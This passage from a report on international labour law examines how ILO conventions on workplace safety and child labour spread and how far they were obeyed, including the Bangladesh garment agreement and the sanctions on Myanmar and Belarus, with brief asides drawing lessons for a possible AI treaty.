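In 2022 the ILO added safe and healthy work to its list of fundamental rights and made both conventions fundamental. Members must now respect the general principle even if they have ratified neither convention. Ratifications of No. 155 then rose from 8 in the four years before the change to 20 in the four years after it, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* and a newspaper report on the Bahamas. The 20 included Italy, France, Japan and Germany.

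Some of these ratifications changed little. France ratified in February 2026, and EUROGIP's *France ratification of Convention No 155 of the International Labor Organization* says this created no new duties for companies because French law already had similar standards. France could presumably have ratified much earlier at almost no cost to its employers, so fear of losing trade does not explain its 45-year delay well. Ratification may instead have been a low priority until the convention's new status raised it.

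The Bahamas ratified both conventions in June 2026, before bringing its laws into line with them. The Tribune's *Gov't ratifies ILO pacts for worker and maternity rights* (2026) reports that the government planned to make those changes over the next three years. Its ratification of No. 155 counts the same as France's, although France already had the required law when it ratified, and neither ratification shows what happens in practice on building sites.

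The newest safety convention, No. 192, deals with biological hazards such as infections caught at work. The conference adopted it in June 2025 by 406 votes to 12, with 13 abstentions, according to EUROGIP's *ILO* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning prevention and protection against biological hazards in the working environment* (2025) showed no ratifications by August 2026. That is not surprising after only 14 months, but a large vote is again a weak guide to how soon governments will bind themselves.

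The ILO's *Convention concerning prevention and protection against biological hazards in the working environment* (No. 192, 2025) makes employers assess the risks with their workers, remove hazards where practicable, and control those that remain. They must also prepare for emergencies and investigate accidents. If they lack the information to assess a risk properly, they must take precautions anyway. A product ban could hardly work against hazards such as influenza, which no country can keep out by forbidding imports.

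Convention No. 192, on biological hazards, is more demanding about enforcement than No. 193, the platform work convention, which only requires "mechanisms" to be in place. Governments must provide adequate resources for inspection, train their inspectors in biological risks and set adequate penalties. They must protect people who report violations, and they must protect employers' trade secrets as long as this does not put workers at risk. They must also publish yearly figures on accidents and diseases, which gives outsiders something to check.

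The table gives the number of current parties to each treaty in this section, according to the Dutch database in the summer of 2026. The figures for Nos. 155 and 187 also include the Bahamas, which the database had not yet added.

| Treaty | Main obligation | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus, 1906 | Ban the making, import and sale of a product | 46 |
| White lead, 1921 (No. 13) | Ban one use of a product | 63 |
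| General safety, 1981 (No. 155) | Keep a national safety policy and require safe workplaces | 93 |
| Asbestos, 1986 (No. 162) | Ban some uses and control the rest | At least 34 |
| Major industrial accidents, 1993 (No. 174) | Require safety systems and reports at dangerous sites | 19 |
| General safety framework, 2006 (No. 187) | Improve national safety systems over time | 76 |
| Biological hazards, 2025 (No. 192) | Assess and control infection risks | 0 |

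The phosphorus treaty has half as many parties as No. 155, although it did far more to remove the danger it addressed. Most states that became independent after white phosphorus matches disappeared had little reason to join. The United States is not a party to any of the seven treaties, but it drove the matches off its market with a tax.

No. 187, the looser of the general conventions, spread faster at first than No. 155. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the promotional framework for occupational safety and health* shows 57 ratifications of No. 187 in its first 16 years, before it became a fundamental convention. No. 155 had 36 after almost 20 years. Britain and Canada have ratified No. 187 but not No. 155. This is consistent with governments preferring duties that leave them more freedom, though No. 187, the later convention, may also have benefited from a more active ILO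 campaign.

### Why a safety system is harder to check than a ban

To enforce a ban on a product, an inspector has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a match contains white phosphorus, and two chemists in different countries should get the same result. Enforcing a duty to manage risk requires judgement. Even if an employer has a written assessment, a training record and an emergency plan, an inspector still has to decide whether the assessment covered the right dangers, whether the staff understood the training and whether the plan would work.

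The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" adds another judgement, because it makes an employer's duty depend on what the precautions would cost and how much they would help. This is sensible for a single workplace, since a hospital and a farm should not take identical precautions against infection. But it makes countries hard to compare. Two governments can enforce the same words at very different levels and both claim to comply, which was also Britain's worry about French overtime.

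Checking compliance also depends on access. Britain could test Swedish matches in London, but it could not inspect the ventilation in a Swedish factory without Sweden's permission. Under most ILO safety conventions, each government inspects its own workplaces and reports on its own compliance.

One might hope to judge safety systems by their results instead, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose a well-run chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and a badly run plant has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of getting through ten years without an accident is

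- 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent, for the well-run plant
- 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, for the badly run plant

Ten years without a major accident are therefore very weak evidence that a plant is safe, even though one of these plants is ten times as dangerous as the other. The difference is easier to see across a whole industry. On average, a country with 100 well-run plants would have about one major accident in ten years, and a country with 100 badly run plants about ten. But a country gets that evidence only after the accidents, and one with three or four plants might never get enough of it.

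Ordinary workplace deaths are more common, so statistics on them are more useful, but those statistics can still mislead about a convention's effect. Deaths fall when workers move from mines to offices, even if the law doesn't change. Recorded deaths can rise when a government starts to count them properly, which it may do because it has just ratified a convention. A convincing study would have to separate the effects of law and inspection from those of changes in industry and record-keeping.

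### The convention on major industrial accidents

The ILO tried to solve part of this problem for the most dangerous plants. In June 1993, less than nine years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, it adopted the *Convention (No. 174) concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, which comes closer than anything else in ILO law to requiring a safety case.

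The convention applies to a site that holds more than a threshold quantity of a hazardous substance, even temporarily. The test is fairly objective, because an inspector can measure how much chlorine is in a tank. But each country's law lists the substances and sets the thresholds, so a plant that counts as a major hazard in one country may not count in another.

The convention excludes military installations, nuclear plants (except for the parts that handle non-radioactive substances) and transport outside the site other than by pipeline. After consulting employers, workers and others who might be affected, a government may also exclude sites that already have equivalent protection. A state that cannot apply the whole convention immediately must draw up a plan to do so within a fixed time.

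Employers must identify any such site they control and notify the authorities. They must then set up a documented system for controlling the hazards. The system must include a study of what could go wrong, including how different substances might interact. It must also cover safe plant design and maintenance, staff training, emergency preparation and consultation with workers.

The safety report describes the site's hazards and how the employer controls them. It resembles a safety case because the employer must justify those measures, not just list its equipment and procedures. For a new site, the employer must prepare the report before operations begin.

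Employers must also revise the report after any change that significantly affects safety, when new technical knowledge makes this appropriate, at intervals set by national law, and whenever the authority asks. For instance, an employer that doubled the amount of a chemical on site could not rely on an analysis of the old quantity.

The convention also includes measures in case the report is wrong. Employers must report major accidents immediately and later submit an analysis of the causes. Authorities must have emergency plans for the area around the site and make sure residents know what to do. Workers may interrupt an activity if they have good reason to believe a major accident is imminent.

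The convention's main weakness is that it does not require the authority to approve the report before the plant opens. The employer only has to send the report to the authority or make it available. The authority must be able to stop an operation that poses an imminent threat of a major accident, but that power is less useful against a plant whose report is merely unconvincing. A government that wants permission to operate to depend on the report would need to require approval in national law.

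The authority must also be able to find the faults in a report written by people who know the plant better than it does. The convention requires qualified staff with enough technical support to inspect, investigate and advise. It does not specify how many inspectors are enough or let foreign experts check their work.

Only 19 states, about a tenth of the ILO's members, have ratified the *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. They include Brazil, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but not Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan or the United States. India did not ratify it until 2008, more than 23 years after the Bhopal disaster. Since early 2013, only Switzerland has ratified it, in 2022.

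The low number of ratifications is a poor measure of how many countries require safety reports. The European Union's Seveso rules, named after the Italian town near a 1976 chemical accident, require them at the most hazardous sites in every member state. Yet only 7 of the 27 EU members have ratified the ILO convention. Chemical companies in the other 20 already bear much of the cost of complying, so fear of that cost is unlikely to be the main reason those countries have not ratified. They may see little benefit in a second set of obligations when EU law already covers their closest trading partners.

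Outside Europe, the cost of applying the convention may matter more. A government with a customs service and a chemist can stop banned matches at the border. To apply the 1993 convention properly, it also needs engineers who can challenge a company's account of its own plant, and it has to keep employing them through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

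## Child labour: near-universal ratification and incomplete compliance

Only 19 states have ratified the convention on major industrial accidents, but in 2020 the convention on the worst forms of child labour became the first that every ILO member had ratified. Even so, ILO and UNICEF's *Methodology of the 2024 ILO-UNICEF Global Estimates of Child Labour* (2025) estimates that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work. The ILO was still using the 138 million figure in June 2026, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *World must accelerate efforts to end child labour* (2026). Weak enforcement explains part of the gap between ratification and practice, but the conventions also do not cover much of the work children do.

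### Three ways to write the rule

The 1919 conference that adopted the hours convention also adopted a minimum age for work in industry. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1949) bars children under 14 from industrial workplaces, including transport, except those where only members of one family work. Each government drew its own line between industry, commerce and agriculture. The ILO also required industrial employers to keep a register of workers under 16, which an inspector could compare with the people on the factory floor.

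Over the next 46 years the ILO adopted nine more minimum-age conventions, including ones for ships, farms, shops, fishing boats and mines. In 1973 it set out to replace them all with a single general rule. *Convention (No. 138) concerning minimum age for admission to employment* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976) requires each state to declare a minimum age of at least 15 and no lower than the age at which compulsory schooling ends. For dangerous work the minimum is 18, or 16 with training and full protection.

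The 1973 convention has several flexibility clauses:

- A state whose economy and schools are "insufficiently developed" may start with a minimum age of 14, but it must keep telling the ILO why it still needs the exception.
- A developing state may limit the convention to certain sectors. It has to include mining, manufacturing, construction, transport and commercial farming, but can leave out small family farms that produce for local consumption and do not regularly hire workers.
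- As under the platform work convention, any state may exclude limited categories of work, but not dangerous work.
- Children may do light work from 13, or from 12 in states that chose 14, if it does not harm their health or schooling.

The 1999 convention covers everyone under 18 but only the worst kinds of work. These are slavery and trafficking, the forced recruitment of child soldiers, prostitution and pornography, illicit activities such as drug trafficking, and work likely to harm a child's health, safety or morals. The convention has no lower standard for poorer countries. Governments have little room to argue about what slavery is, but each decides which jobs count as hazardous, after consulting employers and workers.

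### Why the 1999 convention spread fastest

On 4 August 2020, Tonga became the last of the ILO's 187 member states to ratify the 1999 convention, 21 years after its adoption. UN News' *Convention on worst forms of child labour receives universal ratification* calls it the most rapidly ratified convention in the ILO's history. The 1973 convention had only 46 ratifications after 21 years, according to the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database's *Convention concerning minimum age for admission to employment*.

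The comparison exaggerates the effect of the design, because states also ratified the 1973 convention much faster in the 1990s. Another 30 ratified it between the start of 1995 and mid-June 1999, before governments had a new convention to consider. The ILO was campaigning for its core conventions in those years, and in 1998 it declared that all members must respect the principle of abolishing child labour. Another 55 states had ratified by the end of 2003. The database listed 176 parties in July 2025, but omitted Canada, which ratified in 2016. So a determined campaign could also win ratifications for the more demanding convention, though more slowly.

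The 1999 convention's narrower target still seems to have helped. The United States has never ratified the 1973 convention, but it ratified the 1999 one within six months of its adoption. A government that accepts a general minimum age has to tell parents and employers that work they may consider normal is now illegal, whereas few people will defend selling children for sex. This gave campaigners a clear moral case. Global March, which organised a worldwide march before the 1999 vote, says it brought together more than 7 million people to call for the convention.

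The ILO also helped governments with surveys, schooling and monitoring through a special programme, partly with American money. The 1999 convention calls on members to assist one another. In the adoption model, this aid lowers c, the cost of applying the rule.

Most governments also had few exports to lose. UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) attributes 61 per cent of child labour to agriculture and only 13 per cent to industry. The International Cocoa Initiative's *Summary of the Child Labour Global Estimates 2024* adds that most of the farm work supports the family or takes place on smallholdings. Cocoa is among the exceptions, but a country that took children off subsistence farms would lose few foreign orders. This is consistent with Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's finding that evidence of trade rivalry was weaker for the minimum-age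 convention.

All of these advantages were present from the start, so the dates cannot show which mattered most. Some governments may also have ratified quickly because they expected to change very little. Human Rights Watch (2020) is more hopeful, arguing that ratifying ILO treaties "catalyzes national reforms", and both could be true in different countries.

The minimum ages that states declared under the 1973 convention show the risk of reading too much into formal commitments. The Dutch database lists more than 50 states with a minimum age of 14. But Burundi and Guinea declared 16, a year higher than Germany and Japan did.

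### What the estimates count

| Year | Children in child labour (millions) | Share of all children | In hazardous work (millions) | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 245.5 | 16.0% | 170.5 | 11.1% |
| 2004 | 222.3 | 14.2% | 128.4 | 8.2% |
| 2008 | 215.2 | 13.6% | 115.3 | 7.3% |
| 2012 | 168.0 | 10.6% | 85.3 | 5.4% |
| 2016 | 151.6 | 9.6% | 72.5 | 4.6% |
| 2020 | 160.0 | 9.6% | 79.0 | 4.7% |
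| 2024 | 137.6 | 7.8% | 54.0 | 3.1% |

These ILO and UNICEF figures cover children aged 5 to 17. Statisticians count children under 12 who work at least one hour a week, including unpaid work on a family farm. They count children aged 12 to 14 who work more than 14 hours a week or do hazardous work, and those aged 15 to 17 only if their work is hazardous. Work counts as hazardous if it is in mining, construction or a listed dangerous occupation, or if it takes 43 hours or more a week. The main figures exclude household chores.

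The estimates can include work that the conventions allow, so they do not measure compliance. India's declared minimum age is 14, so a 14-year-old who works 20 hours a week in a shop there may be working legally, but the statisticians would still count that child. They would also count a ten-year-old working on a family farm in a country that had excluded such farms, as the 1973 convention allows.

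In other ways the estimates count too little, because ordinary household surveys cannot reliably find trafficked children, child soldiers or children in prostitution. Hazardous work is the only abuse in the 1999 convention that the surveys can measure reasonably well, so this series cannot show whether the others have become rarer.

The 2024 estimates draw on surveys from 107 countries with about 60 per cent of the world's children. For the rest, the statisticians used a model based on income, employment and similar data. To test it, they estimated the number of working children 150 times, each time leaving out about 15 per cent of the countries. The standard deviation of the results was 4.5 per cent of the estimate for the world and 15 per cent of the estimate for Asia and the Pacific, which accounts for 21 million of the 22 million fall in child labour since 2020. A fall that large is probably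 real, but its exact size is uncertain, and the test would not reveal mistakes in the surveys.

### How much of the fall the treaties explain

The world's child population grew by 230 million between 2000 and 2024, according to UNICEF and the ILO's *Child Labour Global Estimates 2024* (2025). If 16 per cent of children had still been in child labour in 2024, the total would have been about 280 million, twice the actual number. Iniciativa 2025 ALC, a Latin American and Caribbean campaign against child labour, attributes the fall in child labour between 2000 and 2016 to the growing number of ratifications and the laws and policies that followed.

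The regional figures suggest that ratification is not the main reason child labour has declined. In sub-Saharan Africa, almost every country had ratified the 1973 convention by 2012, but the share of children in child labour was 21.4 per cent that year and 21.5 per cent in 2024. In Asia and the Pacific, the share fell from 13.3 per cent in 2008 to 7.4 per cent in 2016, before India had ratified either convention. The many other differences between the two regions, including economic growth and armed conflict, are a likelier explanation.

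The best statistical argument for the 1999 convention is that the entire net decline in child labour between 2000 and 2024 was in hazardous work, which the convention targets. The number of children in hazardous work fell by 116 million, while the number in other child labour rose from 75 million to 84 million.

Economic growth could have produced the same pattern, because it tends to shorten working hours and draw people out of dangerous jobs. The hazardous total is also unusually sensitive to small changes because of how it is defined. A 16-year-old shop assistant who goes from 45 hours a week to 40 is no longer counted at all. The statisticians have updated their list of dangerous occupations too, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall of two-thirds.

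Rising incomes probably explain much of the decline in child labour. The economist Eric Edmonds found that higher household spending accounted for about 80 per cent of the decline among Vietnamese families that escaped poverty in the 1990s. Free schools give children an alternative to work, and parents with fewer children can more easily keep each one in school. But these causes overlap with the law, since a government may ratify a convention, build schools and make attendance compulsory as parts of one policy. There is no reliable estimate of how much each contributed worldwide, but the treaties probably contributed less than the other causes.

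### What studies of laws and ratification found

Boockmann (2010), in *The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor*, compared countries that had ratified the conventions with countries that had not. By 1990, those that had ratified had no less child labour and no better school attendance. He also used 1990s data on individual children to test whether those protected by the 1973 convention were more likely to attend school than unprotected children. In the 2004 version of the study, he reported little evidence that they were.

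These results are a poor guide to the 1999 convention, which came later and brought more aid. The comparison between countries could also hide a real effect if governments with more child labour had more reason to ratify. But Boockmann's finding on individual children is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that many governments accepted the 1973 convention without enforcing it.

*The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor* (Edmonds and Shrestha, 2013) looked for signs of enforcement in data from 59 mostly low-income countries. If employers obeyed a minimum age of 15, for example, few 14-year-olds would have paid jobs and noticeably more 15-year-olds would. In the data, age explained very little about which children worked for pay.

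Minimum ages can reduce child labour under better conditions. In 2015 Mexico raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15, introduced penalties and ratified the 1973 convention. *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2022) compared teenagers whose birth dates put them on either side of the new limit, and found that the change modestly reduced work and increased school enrolment. Mexico is a middle-income country and raised its existing limit by only one year, so a poorer country might not get the same result.

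India's experience shows how a ban can backfire. Its Child Labour Act of 1986 banned employing children under 14 in listed occupations and processes, but it exempted workshops where a family worked for itself and did not cover most farm work. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) used employment surveys from before and after the ban to compare children of the same age whose siblings were either young enough for the ban to apply or old enough to work legally.

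They found that after the ban, children's wages fell relative to adults', children in the affected families became more likely to work, and school enrolment fell. The affected households also spent less, ate fewer calories and owned fewer assets than they would have without the ban.

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that employers pay children less if they might be fined for hiring them. Suppose a poor family needs 100 rupees a week from a child who earns 10 rupees an hour. The child works ten hours. If the risk of a fine leads employers to offer only 8 rupees, the child has to work twelve and a half hours to earn the same amount, or a younger sister has to start working.

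The study measures changes in affected families relative to others, so it does not show that child labour rose in India as a whole. It also did not test an ILO convention, because India did not ratify until 2017. But the 1986 law resembled many laws that governments pass to comply with a convention, in that it covered only some workplaces and did nothing to replace the lost income.

A broader ban might have done better. The economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van argued in 1998 that if all children left the labour market at once, employers would have to compete for adult workers. Adult wages might then rise enough for parents to manage without their children's pay, and the ban would hardly need enforcing. India's ban could not test this, because children could move to work that it did not cover. Even a complete ban would make families poorer if adult wages did not rise enough.

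### The Bangladeshi garment factories

In the early 1990s Bangladesh sold most of its garments to the United States. Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill in 1992 to ban imports made with child labour. It never became law, but the threat led factory owners to dismiss children.

In October 1994 the employers said that 50,000 children had lost their jobs because of Senator Harkin's bill. ShahidulNews, the website of the photographer Shahidul Alam, reproduces that statement and quotes a UNICEF worker who confirmed that "the jobs went overnight". The employers had an interest in blaming Harkin, and the figure is their own, but clearly many children lost their jobs. None of the child workers the website's reporter interviewed had heard of Harkin.

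The dismissals solved the factories' problem with American buyers but gave the children no other source of income. UNICEF later found that some had gone into stone-crushing, street selling and prostitution, all more dangerous than sewing. The threatened ban applied only to export factories, so it pushed some children into work that foreign buyers would not see.

In July 1995 the garment manufacturers' association signed an agreement with the ILO and UNICEF. Factories would stop hiring children under 14. They would not dismiss those they already employed until a survey was complete and the children had school places. Families would receive a small monthly payment to replace part of the lost wages, and factories would offer the children's jobs to adult relatives. The US Department of Labor, which helped pay for the scheme, called it the first attempt to eliminate child labour from an entire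 industrial sector.

Monitors visited about 2,100 factories in 1995 and found children working in 42.5 per cent of them. By 2000 the figure was 4.5 per cent, according to New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry*. The manufacturers, the ILO and UNICEF signed a second agreement in June 2000 to continue the work, as the US Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* records.

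The drop is impressive, but it measures the share of the association's factories that used children, not how many children worked in them or what became of those who left. The agreement also came too late for most of the children dismissed before 1995. Its main improvement was that a child was supposed to have a school place and some income before losing the job. The American threat probably remained necessary, because factory owners had known for years that they employed children and acted only when they might lose their main market.

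Neither the threat nor the agreement depended on Bangladesh having ratified the 1973 convention. Bangladesh ratified it only in 2022, setting a minimum age of 14 and applying the convention only to the sectors it requires.

### How work escapes the rules

Family work is the largest gap. Minimum-age laws usually exempt family farms and businesses that do not regularly hire outsiders, according to *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?*, a review of the evidence. Understandably, few governments want to prosecute parents whose daughter feeds the chickens before school. But the same exemption can also cover a boy who spends all day spraying pesticide on his father's field, unless the government separately bans dangerous work there and can enforce the ban.

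Between 2008 and 2024, the number of children aged 12 to 17 in child labour fell by more than half. The number aged 5 to 11 fell by only 13 per cent, although the conventions allow the fewest exceptions for children that young. About two-thirds of the youngest group work in agriculture, mostly out of reach of labour inspectors, which suggests that weak inspection is part of the reason for the slower decline.

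Governments can also narrow the rule through their own definitions. Under the 1999 convention, each state lists its hazardous jobs, so a job missing from the list may remain legal for a 16-year-old, however dangerous it is. Under the 1973 convention, Senegal excluded unpaid pastoral and rural work by children in a family setting. The exclusion is public, as the convention requires, but children still do this work.

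Companies can move work from a factory that inspectors visit to a smaller workshop or a private home. In Sialkot, the Pakistani city that made most of the world's hand-stitched footballs, contractors passed the stitching to families, and children helped. Under a 1997 agreement, manufacturers moved much of the stitching into registered centres that monitors could visit. That made child labour easier to detect, but some women who could only work at home lost their earnings. Similarly, if an AI safety rule covered only named companies, those companies could avoid it by paying a company not named in the rule to train a model for them.

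Factory employers can hide a child or lie about the child's age. ShahidulNews describes a girl in a Bangladeshi factory who knew she was under age and had to hide whenever foreign buyers came. The 1973 convention requires employers to keep a register of workers under 18, with ages certified "wherever possible". That qualification was probably unavoidable in countries where many births go unregistered, but it means a 13-year-old can claim to be 15 and an inspector may have no document to disprove it.

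There are also too few inspectors for the number of places where children work. One inspector might check a factory with 500 workers in a day, but checking 500 children on family farms might mean visiting hundreds of holdings, some far from a road. Enforcement has often been poor even in factories, which are easier to inspect. India has had rules on children in factories since 1881, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report that weak enforcement forced the government to keep updating them.

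The government of Uzbekistan itself sent children to pick cotton, even after it had ratified both conventions, so more inspectors would not have helped much there.

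## Reports, complaints and sanctions inside the ILO

When a government breaks a convention, as Uzbekistan's did in the cotton fields, nobody can rely on its own inspectors to stop it, so the ILO supervises governments from outside. It can question a government, publish criticism, investigate a complaint and, as a last resort, ask other countries to act. It cannot fine a state, and its investigators need the government's permission to enter the country.

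### Reports and public questions

Supervision begins with governments' reports on their own law and practice. States report every three years on the fundamental conventions they have ratified, alternating between partial and full reports, and every six years on most of the others. From 2027, according to the ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026), a single report will cover all the conventions a state has ratified on one subject, such as child labour or wages. In a sample timetable, an imaginary country files 25 reports in eight years. The ILO suspended regular reporting in 2026 to prepare for the change, although governments still owed first reports and any that the supervisors had specially requested.

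Reporting takes staff time, which can be a burden for a small labour ministry, but it requires almost nothing of employers. A government can describe its laws at length while saying little about its factories. Unions and employers' associations can send in the missing information themselves.

A Committee of Experts reads both. The Governing Body appoints its 20 members as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They write a "direct request" when they have a technical question or need more information, and an "observation" when they find a serious problem, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains.

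Other governments will see the new reports only after the experts have examined them, and the reporting government can mark parts as restricted, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). That makes the reports less useful for reassuring rivals. In the 1920s the British government wanted to know how France applied its overtime rules, and a delayed account from the French government, with parts held back, would hardly have satisfied the British.

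At the annual conference, a committee of government, employers' and workers' delegates picks some of the experts' observations for public discussion, and the governments concerned have to explain themselves. Most governments are not called in any given year. In June 2026 the committee discussed cases from 23 member states, about one in eight, and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, according to Türkiye's Ministry of Labour and Social Security. The discussion causes a government some embarrassment and leaves a public record that unions, courts and trading partners can use against it.

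### Complaints and inquiries

Employers' and workers' organisations can also make a "representation", a formal claim that a state is breaking a convention it has ratified. Claims that union rights have been violated usually go to a separate Committee on Freedom of Association, whose 18 members come equally from governments, employers and workers. It accepts cases against any ILO member, including those that never ratified the conventions on union rights.

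The most serious procedure is a complaint under Article 26 of the ILO constitution. The Governing Body may appoint a commission of inquiry, whose three independent members establish the facts and recommend changes. The government must then say whether it accepts the recommendations or wants to take the case to the International Court of Justice.

The figures in the table come from different dates. *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms*, by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, gives undated totals for representations and freedom of association cases. The International Organisation of Employers' *ILO Supervisory System* (2025) counts complaints and inquiries up to March 2025.

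| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the state have ratified? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Employers' and workers' organisations | Yes | 252 |
| Freedom of association case | Mostly employers' and workers' organisations | No | Over 3,300 |
| Article 26 complaint | Another state that ratified the convention, a conference delegate or the Governing Body | Yes | Against 50 of 187 members |
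| Commission of inquiry | The Governing Body, usually after a complaint | Yes | 15 |
| Article 33 | The Governing Body recommends action and the conference votes | Yes | 3 |

Inquiries are rare partly because they are slow and expensive. In June 2025 the Governing Body chose three people to investigate Nicaragua, but it did not settle the budget of about US$810,000 until the following spring. The ILO pays for the inquiry, so the burden on the accused government is mainly the attention it attracts.

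The Governing Body often postpones deciding whether to open an inquiry and uses the possibility of one to press for reform. Bangladesh, for example, faces a complaint about labour inspection and union rights. It agreed to a road map of reforms and has adopted an ordinance amending its labour law, and the Governing Body has put off any further step until at least March 2027. Postponement may achieve more than an inquiry would, but it also allows a government to make just enough progress to get another delay.

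Ratifying a convention exposes a state to complaints. In November 2025 the Governing Body agreed to consider a complaint against Saudi Arabia about forced labour, wages and discrimination. It rejected the parts based on No. 155, the general safety convention, and on a convention about migrant workers, because Saudi Arabia had ratified neither. Every ILO member is supposed to respect the principle behind No. 155, but nobody can use this procedure against a state that has not ratified the convention. A government that expects complaints therefore has a reason not to ratify.

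If a state ignores an inquiry's recommendations, Article 33 lets the Governing Body recommend that the conference take whatever action it considers "wise and expedient". The 1919 constitution referred explicitly to measures "of an economic character", but a 1946 amendment removed the phrase. The decision to act is partly political. Venezuela, for example, has failed to carry out an inquiry's recommendations, and in November 2025 the Governing Body deplored its lack of progress without invoking Article 33.

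### Myanmar from 1996 to 2013

Myanmar's army made villagers carry its supplies and build roads without pay, although the country had ratified the 1930 convention on forced labour. A complaint in 1996 led to an inquiry, which found "widespread and systematic use" of forced labour. According to the ILO, the Governing Body first invoked Article 33 in 2000.

The conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure they were not helping forced labour to continue. It prescribed no particular sanction, so a government could cut off trade, write a letter or conclude that its relations were already in order.

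The military government gave way slowly. In 2002 it accepted an ILO liaison officer in the country, and in 2007 it agreed that victims could complain through that officer without being punished. In 2012 Myanmar replaced the colonial-era laws that had let officials demand labour from villagers. The ILO eased its measures that year and lifted the last of them in 2013.

Myanmar was also under heavy pressure from outside the ILO throughout this period. The European Union had withdrawn trade preferences over forced labour in 1997, and the United States banned new investment that year and imports in 2003. The generals also wanted to end the country's isolation and began handing power to a partly civilian government in 2011. The most important legal change came only after that handover began, 12 years after the conference acted, so Article 33 probably did not cause it alone.

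Foreign sanctions gave Myanmar's government a reason to make concessions, but the ILO seems to have influenced which ones it made. The inquiry had specifically asked for new village laws and for the punishment of officials who used forced labour. The complaints channel gave victims a way to report forced labour, which a trade embargo could not, and gave the ILO evidence from villages it would otherwise have struggled to reach.

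### Myanmar after the coup

The army seized full power again in February 2021. A second inquiry, covering union rights as well as forced labour, reported in 2023, and on 5 June 2025 the conference invoked Article 33 by consensus, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The next day Myanmar's labour ministry called the decision politically motivated and said it would not affect any businesses, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025).

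The first results were meagre. In November 2025 the Governing Body found no concrete action on the inquiry's recommendations. It called for an end to the torture of trade unionists and to the forced recruitment of people, including children, into the army. It also asked the authorities not to restrict the ILO's bank account and to sort out visas for ILO staff. By spring 2026 the authorities had released some detained unionists, but the Governing Body said this fell well short of credible progress.

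Other countries could apply more pressure than they have. At a special sitting of the conference committee in June 2026, the global union federation IndustriALL called for sanctions, diplomatic isolation and an end to preferential trade agreements. On 24 November, more than 17 months after the resolution, IndustriALL was still urging the European Union to withdraw Myanmar's trade benefits (*EU Myanmar trade*, 2026). EU governments had joined the consensus in Geneva, but that did not oblige them to give up anything.

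The labour ministry may therefore have been largely right about the effect on business. Even so, the government seems to care about its standing in the ILO. Radio Free Asia's Burmese service reported that in September 2026 the government sought support from other South-East Asian countries to get back into ILO meetings. Myanmar's unions also still consider the ILO worth using. In November their confederation filed a new complaint about the regime's tax and remittance demands, and the ILO is due to consider it early in 2027 (Aung Naing, 2026, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands*).

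### Belarus

The ILO waited much longer to act against Belarus. A commission it set up in 2003 to investigate violations of union rights there reported in 2004, but the conference did not invoke Article 33 until 12 June 2023. The vote was 301 to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023).

Reported progress in Belarus partly explains the delay. ILO representatives said that relations between the Belarusian authorities, employers and independent unions had improved over the years, but that all these gains were lost after 2020, Salidarnast reported in 2024. Belarus had a disputed presidential election and mass protests in 2020. The government later moved to destroy the main independent union confederation, which had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By March 2023, the government had imprisoned several union leaders and was dissolving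 their unions, according to Scoop's *Belarus: ILO tightens pressure over workers' rights violations*. The Governing Body then froze all ILO dealings with Belarus except those aimed at making it carry out the inquiry's recommendations.

One of the prisoners, the confederation's chairman, was a member of the Governing Body. By November 2025 Belarus had released him and another union leader, but it kept their passports and did not resume paying their pensions. ILO pressure may have helped, but Belarus was also freeing political prisoners that year while negotiating with the United States over sanctions. In spring 2026 the Governing Body again noted a lack of progress, and the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) quoted a similar judgement by the Committee of Experts.

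Both governments refuse mainly because they see independent unions as a threat to their hold on power. Trade competition has little to do with it, so assurances that rival exporters will also respect union rights do not help. In the adoption model, they are unwilling countries, and the penalties so far have been too small to change that. An AI treaty would meet the same resistance from any government that saw unrestrained AI development as essential to its own survival.

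### The dispute over strikes

Supervisors can judge whether a state complies with a convention only if they know what it requires. The ILO's employers and workers disagreed for decades about whether Convention No. 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, covers strikes, which it does not mention. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and concluded in 1992 that the convention covered them.

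Employers had begun to challenge the experts in 1989. They argued that the drafters had deliberately left strikes out and that the experts had no authority to make new law. Workers replied that a right to strike is part of the freedom to organise, and that nobody can supervise a convention without interpreting it.

In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that concerned No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. Employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the conference committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year. Governments accused of breaking other conventions, such as those on forced labour or child labour, therefore escaped examination too. The committee resumed examining cases the following year, but it has kept the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual cases ever since.

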